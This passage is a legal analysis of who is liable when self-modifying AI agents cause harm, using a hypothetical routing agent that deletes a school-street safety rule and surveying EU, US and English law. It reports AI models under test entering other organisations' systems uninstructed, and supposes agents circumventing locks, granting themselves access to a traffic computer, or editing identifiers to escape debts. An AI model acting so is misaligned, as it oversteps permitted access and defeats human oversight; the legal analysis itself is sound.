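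*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies the boundary between anticipated adaptation and substantial modification as a particular difficulty for agents. It concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This seems right, since a provider who cannot tell how an agent has changed cannot show that the changes were the planned ones. The conclusion does not cover an agent that changes often but keeps a readable version of every edit, because its changes can be traced. The paper also found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents whose behaviour changes while they run.

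An agent that only plans routes is probably not high-risk. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating work according to people's individual behaviour, so an agent might become high-risk if it modified itself and started giving the tightest rounds to the fastest drivers. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Until those duties apply, an injured person will rarely be able to rely on a breach of them to establish a presumption of defect.

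In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out approval in advance in more detail. Since 2022 it has been able to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. Its guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices asks for a plan with three parts:

- a description of the specific modifications that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model and decide whether the results are good enough
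- an assessment of their benefits and risks, both individually and together

Those changes then need no new application, even if the software makes them automatically. If a change falls outside the plan, the ordinary rules require the manufacturer to work out whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or would alter the device's intended use. If so, the manufacturer needs new authorisation before it sells the changed device.

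A similar plan for the courier's agent might allow between five and eight minutes for each stop, require a test on simulated routes before any change takes effect, and prohibit edits to the school-street rule. A four-minute stop would then need new approval. This approach works well for numerical settings and scheduled retraining, but much less well for an agent that can write anything into its instructions, because nobody can list every possible instruction in advance. The developer would have to restrict the agent to changes the developer could describe and test, which would make self-editing safer but less useful.

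### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does little about an operator who was merely careless. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring fault-based claims under national law. People could have brought these claims against operators as well as developers, for any loss that national law recognises, including losses from discrimination.

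The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume that a company had breached its duty if it refused. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. The claimant would first have had to establish the fault, show that it had probably influenced the system, and prove that the system's output caused the damage. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

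That presumption addresses a weakness in claims about self-modification. The cyclist might prove that the courier's managers carelessly ignored the agent's edits and that the new route led to the crash. It would be harder to prove that a manager who read the edits would have noticed the danger and restored the old rule.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. There are also arguments for withdrawal on the merits. The revised Product Liability Directive already covers injuries from AI and eases the burden of proof, and companies are still adapting to it and to the AI Act. More rules could add cost and confusion before anyone knows how well these two work.

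Critics reply that the withdrawal leaves people who suffer other kinds of loss dependent on 27 national laws, often without access to the evidence. According to Tran (2026), *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, both directives recognise that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in obtaining evidence. Only one of the two became law. The European Parliament is divided over AI liability, and Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green MEP who said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach.

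The Product Liability Directive already covers an exploding charger. Critics who oppose withdrawing the proposed AI Liability Directive would have a stronger example in a recruitment agent that rewrites its own selection rules and begins to reject older applicants. The Product Liability Directive does not compensate an applicant who loses a job this way, because they have suffered no injury or property damage. The employer also holds the evidence. The withdrawn proposal would have helped that applicant. It would have done much less for someone harmed by a careful operator's agent, because the claimant would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

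## What must an injured person prove in an American or English court?

Fault is also the usual basis for a claim in the United States and England. A cyclist who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the crash, that the connection between them is close enough for liability to be fair, and that the cyclist suffered damage. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) explains that American courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and the closeness of the connection, which lawyers call proximate cause. A company that did not expect its agent's edit can therefore make much the same argument on all three issues.

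### Duty

The courier company clearly owes a duty, because anyone who sends vans onto the road must take care not to hit people, however they plan the routes. The software company never dealt with the cyclist, and in the United States its duty may depend on the state. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin don't consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Most others do, and they usually look at the particular injury or risk. A judge may end the case before a jury hears it if the question is whether the company could have foreseen a four-minute rule, but will probably let it continue if the question is whether routing software might cause road accidents.

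Abungu wants courts to accept in advance that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The argument is that developers choose complex models because they perform better, so they should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. A developer could reply that nobody knows how to build an equally capable model that people can fully understand. That reply is much weaker for self-modification, because the software company could have used the same model and locked the file.

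English law is similarly uncertain. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews English law, describes long supply chains in which it is unclear who owes the injured person a duty. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks that supplying software updates could help establish that an application's developer owes a duty of care. A software company that keeps updating its agent would then struggle to argue that its responsibility ended at the sale. But a duty that arises from looking after customers might not extend to someone who isn't a customer, such as a passing cyclist.

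### Breach

To decide whether a defendant was careless, a court considers how likely harm was, how serious it might be and what precautions were available. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a manager paid $30 an hour would need ten minutes a day, 250 days a year, to read the agent's edits. That costs $1,250 a year. If reading them would remove a one in 200 yearly chance of a $400,000 accident, the expected saving is $2,000, so it is careless not to read them. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the comparison explains why cheap precautions matter so much in these cases.

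Self-modification often makes breach easier to prove, because the cyclist can also criticise the earlier decisions to allow the edits and not to read them. A software company that knew the agent would change but tested only the baseline version left out an obvious part of the testing.

Breach is hard to prove against a careful defendant. The Law Commission gives the example of a thoroughly tested domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning, perhaps because it mistook the child for rubbish. Such an injury is foreseeable, but makers who took all reasonable precautions are not liable in negligence. The resident whose leg was broken by the runaway trolley would probably lose for the same reason. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot remove the risk from AI agents.

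*The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that the developers best placed to discover harmful behaviour have little incentive to look for it. This is only partly true, because courts consider what a defendant should have known as well as what it knew, so a developer cannot safely ignore published research on drift. But the concern is reasonable for dangers that only the developer's own tests would reveal.

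### Causation and damage

The cyclist must show that the edit led to the crash and that the defendant's carelessness allowed the edit to take effect. Running the baseline version on the same deliveries could help show whether the edit led to the crash, but not what a manager would have done after reading the file. It seems obvious that almost anyone would have restored the school-street rule, but a manager might have approved every one of a long series of harmless-looking edits.

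The Law Commission warns that if nobody knows why an AI system produced an output, it may be difficult to prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Edits to text reduce this difficulty if someone kept the old file, while changes to weights may make it worse. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce's final statement expands on "material contribution", an English doctrine under which a claimant can sometimes succeed by proving that a breach contributed more than trivially to an injury with several causes. The doctrine might help if several companies' failures combined, but courts have mostly used it in disease and medical treatment cases.

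A defendant may also argue that the agent's edit was an intervening cause, which broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the crash. Abungu cites scholars who think that an AI system's unforeseeable actions often break the chain. The Law Commission describes an intervening cause as something unconnected with the defendant's conduct. That description hardly fits an edit that the software company's program made with the courier's permission. It would fit much better if a stranger had broken in and rewritten the file. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

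Self-modification does not change how an injured person proves damage. The cyclist can show a broken bone and a hospital bill whether the van followed an original rule or an edited one. People who lose only money generally find it much harder to recover in negligence, however the system changed. Shambaugh complained of harm to his reputation, so he would more naturally sue for defamation.

### Foreseeing the general kind of harm

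English courts do not require a defendant to foresee exactly how an injury would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The workers' employer was liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

American courts mostly take the same approach to breach. Abungu repeats an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they created the same range of dangers. Proximate cause is less predictable. Courts often ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, but a claim can still fail if the chain of events was too strange or the defendant had no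 reason to think the victim was in danger.

Foreseeability matters because people cannot guard against a danger they have no reason to expect. A company that knows about drift in general can lock its safety rules and read the edits. The cyclist's injury is also ordinary, since being hit by a van is what people fear from a badly planned delivery round.

The Law Commission sees a problem with this reasoning because, with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected". If any harm from an agent counts as foreseeable, foreseeability no longer limits liability. But the cyclist must still prove carelessness, which protects a company that prepared sensibly for surprises. Abungu's proposal keeps this protection because it relaxes the foreseeability test mainly for duty and leaves juries to examine the facts when they consider breach and proximate cause.

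### When the product was safe on the day of sale

Product liability could help an American claimant who cannot prove that the defendant was careless. The rules vary by state, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement, the claimant must show that the product was defective when the defendant sold or distributed it. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

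If the software company produces the original file, the cyclist's best answer, as under EU law, is that the agent's freedom to drop safety rules was itself a defect on the day of sale. The cyclist can also easily describe an alternative design, in which the company puts the school-street rule in a locked file and lets the agent edit everything else, with little loss of usefulness. The case would be harder if the company sold the agent before researchers had documented drift, because the risk must have been foreseeable.

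The company could also argue that the product had changed substantially since the sale. New York's highest court accepted this defence in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), in which an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine and a worker's hand went through it. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim continue against the maker of a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to be removable, because a jury could find the forklift defective for being usable without the guard. A routing agent that can edit its own safety rules resembles the forklift more than the moulding machine. The defence would be weaker still if nobody at the courier company touched the file, since it normally concerns changes made by someone other than the manufacturer.

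Sellers may also have a duty to warn about dangers they discover after a sale. The Restatement requires a warning if a reasonable seller would give one, considering four conditions:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk
- it can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning
- the risk is serious enough to justify the effort

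These conditions fit AI agents well, because a company that sends overnight updates can usually contact every customer. *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) concerned a meat grinder whose guard someone had removed. New York's highest court also held there that a manufacturer may have to warn about an alteration even when it defeats a claim about the design. But not every state recognises a duty to warn after sale, and the Restatement generally doesn't require sellers to recall or repair a product. In the EU, by contrast, a manufacturer can remain liable for later defects because it is able to send updates.

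### Is the software a product?

The cyclist can use these rules only if the agent is a product. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, writes that American courts traditionally treated software as a service, which often ruled out strict liability. The Restatement excludes services, but UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* says the Restatement's notes mention many commentators who wanted software treated as a product.

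The best-known recent ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using a chatbot. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that its chatbot was software, not a physical good. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the design claims continue. UIC Law Library explains that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it.

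This distinction should help the cyclist because, although an instruction file consists of words, the complaint is about software that could drop a safety rule, not about an opinion in the file. The ruling would help Shambaugh less, because an attack on a programmer's reputation is much closer to expression.

*Garcia* is only an early-stage trial court decision, and scenarica's *The Warning Label* reports that the case settled before an appeal court could consider it. Other courts may soon have to decide the question. In February 2026, an order coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In April, a federal judge let another death case involving ChatGPT continue, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the ruling concerned overlap with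 state cases, not whether ChatGPT is a product.

### Why an AI agent is not an employee

The courier company would be vicariously liable for a human route planner who carelessly dropped the school-street rule, but an AI agent does not fit the American definition of an agency relationship. Under that definition, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot give that agreement. Colligan Law notes that the law traditionally treated a program as an instrument of the person using it.

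Kolt finds agency law more useful for identifying problems than for supplying ready-made solutions. For example, a user who tells an agent to make a million dollars on a shopping website has not said which methods are allowed. If the agent modifies itself, its working rules may also no longer be the ones its user saw. Employers usually deal with such problems by paying, supervising and disciplining workers, but Kolt doubts that similar methods will work on systems that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret.

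A court could extend vicarious liability to AI agents by analogy. That would help the resident injured by the trolley, because the company would be liable even though its manager was careful. But the court would first have to decide what counts as carelessness by a program. If a manager ignores dangerous edits while doing their job, the company is already liable for that negligence, whether or not the agent counts as an employee.

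Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, think the misfit is more serious. They imagine a hiring agent that learns to rank people from marginalised groups lower. The bias might come from the developer's training data, the employer's settings or the agent's own adaptation, and a court may be unable to tell which. They conclude there is "no clear path to hold the organization liable".

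This seems wrong for their own example, because a rejected applicant does not need to treat the AI agent as an employee. Discrimination law applies directly to the employer. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless it can justify the practice. English law has a similar rule against indirect discrimination. Neither country requires the applicant to show whether the bias came from training, settings or adaptation. The developer may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a company supplying screening software could itself face discrimination claims as a legal agent of the employers using the software.

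An investigator may also be able to trace the origin of the bias. If the employer kept the baseline version, the investigator could give it and the current version the same applications, changing only details such as names. If only the current version showed bias, that would suggest the bias came from adaptation. Restoring the original settings could then help separate the employer's choices from the agent's.

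Mukherjee and Chang's argument is stronger outside discrimination law, because the injured person must usually prove fault there. If the old versions are gone, a court may also be unable to divide the cost fairly between the developer and the employer, but one or both may still be liable.

### The defence that California removed

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*, 2025). The bill as first introduced covered only those who developed or used AI (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, 2025), and legislators later added those who modified it.

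The software company therefore cannot escape liability just by arguing that the agent rewrote the rule itself. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen such an edit, that the crash would have happened anyway, or that the courier ignored warnings. The forbidden and permitted arguments may be hard to separate in practice. If the company argues that "the agent changed itself in a way nobody could have predicted", a judge might have to tell the jury to consider only the part about foreseeability.

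The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition should make it harder for defendants to argue that an edit was an intervening cause merely because no human made it. AB 316 also lets defendants argue that another "person or entity" was at fault. An AI agent is probably neither, so a jury should not assign it a share of the fault, for which nobody would pay damages. AB 316 would not help the resident injured by the trolley, whose difficulty is proving that anyone was careless.

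### A federal bill on modified systems

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Developers could be liable for careless design or inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, so Shambaugh's harm would have been a recognised type if the bill had applied.

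An operator would be liable as a developer if it intentionally misused a system and caused harm, or if it made a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a deliberate change by a deployer that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use. A change that only reduces risk doesn't count.

An agent's own edit would almost certainly not qualify. The agent is not a deployer, because a deployer must be a person or organisation. If the software was designed to edit itself, the developer also anticipated such changes. A claimant might argue that the courier made a deliberate change by switching on self-editing, but a developer who supplies the switch can expect customers to use it.

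| How the rule changed | Product claim under current law | Claim under the AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| The software company sent an update | Against the software company | Against the software company |
| A courier manager rewrote it | Often difficult, because the buyer altered the product | Against the courier if the change was unanticipated and altered how the agent works |
| The agent edited it, as designed | Against the software company for the design | Against the software company, not the courier |
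| The agent got around a lock | Against the software company for a weak lock | Against the software company, not the courier |

This would usually leave the original developer as the defendant, which seems fair if it designed the self-editing. But an operator that carelessly ignored its agent's edits would not be liable as a developer, because ignoring an edit is neither a deliberate change nor intentional misuse. It would be liable in the developer's place only if the developer was insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The cyclist could probably still sue the courier for negligence under state law, which the bill replaces only where the two conflict.

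The bill would keep the rule that a defect must exist at the time of sale. Its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", but only those that result from the processes used to produce the system. A court would have to decide whether learning after the sale is one of those processes. Courts could also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Lanphear doubts that anyone can say what ordinarily happens with a large AI model, and saying so would be even harder if every customer's agent had changed differently.

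Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the latest action. Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass as written. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### English product law and the taskforce's statement

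English claimants can rely on strict product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Act was written when most products were physical, and it's unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. A producer also has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, so the cyclist would need the same argument about the agent's design as in the United States. The Law Commission is reviewing these rules, and Freshfields quotes it as saying the regime "has not kept pace" with digital technology.

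The taskforce is more confident about the rest of English law. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce thinks existing law can resolve most AI disputes without special legislation, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. That view would probably help the model developer in the courier's case. The taskforce's statement is not binding, but judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

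The taskforce also discusses contributory negligence, which reduces compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. One of its examples is a user who fails to intervene when errors first appear. The rule would not affect a cyclist who had never heard of the agent, but it could reduce the courier's compensation if the courier sued the software company for its own losses after ignoring months of strange edits.

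The Law Commission is more cautious than the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, and warns that autonomous and adaptive systems could leave nobody liable. It adds that this would not always be a fault in the law, since there are already some injuries for which nobody has to pay. The taskforce has a different role, which includes promoting the use of English law for new technology, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), so its optimism is unsurprising.

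Its optimism is fairly convincing in the courier case, where a readable rule changed overnight and nobody checked it, but less so if the change was in the agent's weights or the operator has deleted the old files. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) quotes the head of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, as saying that proving what caused an AI harm needs to be easier. English law has no equivalent of the EU's new presumptions for technically complex products, so a claimant who cannot reconstruct what the agent changed may lose even if somebody was careless.

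## Can anyone be punished, and could the AI system itself be liable?

A prosecutor has much more to prove than the cyclist does. Criminal courts in the United States and England convict only if guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, and most serious offences require both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, most ordinary American offences require that the defendant acted knowingly, meaning aware of the facts that made their conduct criminal. The courier's managers didn't know that the agent had dropped the school-street rule. They could easily have found out, which may make them negligent, but it doesn't mean they acted knowingly.

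Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts treat people as knowing something if they believe it is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who saw one alarming edit and then turned off the notifications might be wilfully blind, but one who merely neglected to open the file would not be.

Some offences require only *recklessness*, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Just Security describes three American cases that illustrate how much awareness this takes. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew about the design flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but found no basis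 for charging the company. A California jury, however, convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, she had disregarded advice to muzzle the dogs, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to control them.

An operator who has only read that self-changing agents can become less safe is in a position closer to Uber's than to Knoller's, but each incident the operator ignores makes the case more like Knoller's. Suppose the courier's agent had dropped a safety rule several times, and each time a manager had restored the rule and switched self-editing back on. A prosecutor could then show that the managers knew about this particular danger, not just about drift in general, and the old versions of the file that the company kept would help to convict it.

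If the cyclist had died in England, prosecutors could also consider corporate manslaughter under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A company commits this offence if the way it organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and its senior management played a substantial part in the breach. No individual needs to have known about the four-minute rule. The offence suits self-modification better than most, because failing to assign anyone to read the edits is an organisational failure. But "gross" is a high standard, and one unread edit would probably not meet it.

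Developers are harder to prosecute for what a customer's agent does, because an accomplice must usually intend to help with the crime. Just Security contrasts FedEx, which kept shipping for online pharmacies despite official warnings, with Backpage, whose staff rewrote prostitution advertisements to get round the website's own rules. Prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial, but convicted several Backpage executives. A software company that offers self-editing to every customer looks much more like FedEx.

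### The 2026 intrusions

In 2026, four AI companies disclosed that models under test had entered other organisations' computer systems. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's entered the systems of three organisations. Meta and Google made similar disclosures. The companies did not report any of these incidents as cases of self-modification, but the incidents raise the same problem of intent, because the software did something that would probably be a crime if a person had done it, and nobody had told it to.

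At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's case. He said the result would read like an indictment that included a confession. But the substitution also adds an element missing from the case, a mind that can form an intention.

The obvious law to use is the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department policy that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, would not bring a charge under the present law. Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an AI agent intends something,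 it will be hard to attribute that intention to the company.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, disagrees. He argues in Johnson's article that only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know its models could behave this way, and that a repetition would be at least "knowing". His argument has some force, but it conflates two kinds of knowledge. A company may know that its model could enter someone else's system without knowing that it is doing so now. Knowing that it could is better evidence of recklessness than of a "knowing" act.

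Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to a CFAA provision that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby recklessly causes damage. They think a prosecutor could use it against a company that deliberately disables a powerful model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks. They advise companies to record their risk assessments and who approved each decision, since a documented analysis can be a defence.

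The difficulty is that this provision covers reckless damage only if the access was intentional. Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't want to damage them. A company that meant to keep its model inside a test had no such aim, and neither does a courier that lets its agent rewrite its delivery rules.

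Intent is easier to establish when a company chooses where its agent goes. Wu (2026) describes a civil case in which a federal court ordered Perplexity, an AI search company, to stop using its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop, which was the agent's intended job.

Criminal charges over the test incidents look unlikely for now. Tucker reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, wants to focus on people who create models to commit crimes, although a June executive order told prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that nobody had brought charges by 13 October, though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry. A civil negligence claim would not require proof of intent, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that further incidents could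 make such breaches easier to call foreseeable.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the CFAA so that a lack of human intent matters less. In a press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, Hawley "announced" their AI Agent Accountability Act, but Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. It is not law, and it faces the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

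The bill would create criminal and civil liability for operators and developers. Mills reports that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, and a developer for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. 葉 (2026), in the Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, adds that the US attorney general and state attorneys general could both prosecute, and that Murphy wants executives to face prison in some cases.

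The reports differ on what an operator must know. In Mills's version, knowing that the agent is running may be enough. In 葉's version, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause the damage, which very few operators would. It is also unclear how an agent can be reckless, because people are reckless when they are aware of a risk and ignore it, and current law does not recognise that awareness in software. A court might have to read "recklessly" as describing the operator, or invent a test of recklessness for machines.

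The bill is tough on developers because "had reason to know" is close to the ordinary test for negligence, which legislators seldom use for serious crimes. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), however, describes Hawley's plan as covering "reckless design", which is harder to prove. A software company that never considered whether its agent might install a hacking tool could be careless without being reckless, so its liability could depend on the bill's final wording.

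To compare the bill with the present law, suppose the courier company knowingly lets its agent rewrite its own instructions and install tools. The agent gives itself permission to enter the city's traffic-control computer to look for better traffic data, and damages the computer.

| What the operator knew | CFAA today | The bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could rewrite itself | Almost certainly no offence | Liable only if knowing that the agent is running is enough |
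| The agent had entered another company's computer before | Doubtful, because a known risk is not an intention | Probably liable |
| The agent had written this particular rule, and the operator left it running | Probably an offence | Liable |

Self-modification helps the operator under present law, because the harmful instruction is not the operator's own. It would help less under the bill and might even count against the operator, since someone who lets an agent acquire new tools without checking them has skipped the simplest safeguard. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA is the right solution, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Ohm would prefer strict liability for developers.

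The bill covers only hacking. It would do nothing about the cyclist's injury or the attack on Shambaugh.

### People still want someone to punish

Danaher argued in 2016 that when an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it, and that robots will cause more of these harms as they do more. A robot is not a fitting target, because it lacks the capacities that make punishment deserved. Its makers and users often aren't either, because they neither intended the harm nor ignored a known danger. Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but no one deserves it.

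Compensation cannot fill a gap in punishment as it fills a gap in liability, because an insurer can pay for someone else's accident but nobody can go to prison on another person's behalf. Danaher worried that people would find scapegoats, or lose respect for a legal system that punished nobody. He also thought that people who consider retribution a bad reason for punishment might welcome fewer chances for it.

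Scapegoating is a realistic danger. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that blame may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had over the AI. They use the Uber case as an example. It is an imperfect example because the backup driver was distracted and at fault. In the courier's case, the nearest human is the van driver, who was hurrying to meet a schedule the agent had written overnight. A prosecutor could charge the driver with careless driving that same week and might never look at the instruction file.

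*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of whether people want to punish machines, with 3,559 participants in all. Participants wanted to punish automated agents for harm, even though they did not think the agents had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would deter the agents or achieve retribution, and were unwilling to let them own assets. The people most inclined to fine an AI system might therefore also oppose letting it own the money needed to pay.

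Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha returned to the subject in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants. When an AI system's decision seemed more unfair or harmful, people blamed its designers and users more, but this made little or no difference to how much they blamed the system itself. That depended on whether they thought blaming a machine was appropriate at all. Making the system explainable did not change how much people blamed it, its designers or its users.

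That last result counts against the hope that a readable edit will settle public anger. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) is more directly relevant to operators. It reports that people blame a human more when the human could in theory have taken over, even if there was no time to do so. A switch that turns off self-editing might also increase the blame people place on operators, and with better reason, since the courier's managers had all night to use it.

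These experiments are about AI systems in general, so they don't show whether people would blame the courier less because its agent wrote the rule. Researchers could easily test that by having two groups read about the same crash and telling only one group that the agent had changed its own instructions. The existing results show how people feel, which doesn't determine whether a program is guilty, however strongly people want to punish it.

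### Making the AI system a legal person

A *legal person* is anything that can have legal rights and duties and can be sued. Companies are legal persons, although they have no minds. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good the damage they caused. The Parliament stated in the same resolution that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. By 2020 the Parliament also opposed it, and adopted a text stating that AI systems are not legal persons.

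Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, revive the idea in a more flexible form. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants because doing so is useful, so it need not determine whether an AI system is conscious. A society could also grant only part of the bundle, for instance by making an AI system open to lawsuits and penalties without letting it vote.

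Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be no human to sue. They compare the agent to a ship. When a ship causes damage and its owner is far away or hidden behind a chain of companies, maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

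Self-modification raises the question of whether the system on trial is still the one that caused the harm. Suppose the cyclist sues the routing agent and the trial takes place a year later. By then, the agent has rewritten its instructions 300 times, replaced most of its memory and moved to a different language model. It may have only its name in common with the agent that wrote the four-minute rule.

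Leibo and colleagues answer this by requiring a stable "address", such as an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identity, by which people can find the agent and hold it to its obligations. A ship remains the same defendant after getting a new engine, and so does a company after replacing all its staff. This seems right for compensation, as long as the address stays linked to the same fund. But the agent would have to be unable to change its address. An attacker gave Ash a new name by changing its memory file, and an agent that can edit its own identifier can escape its debts in the same way. The rule would also have to cover copies. If the courier opened another depot and the two depots' copies of the agent then changed in different ways, a court would need to know whether it had one defendant or two.

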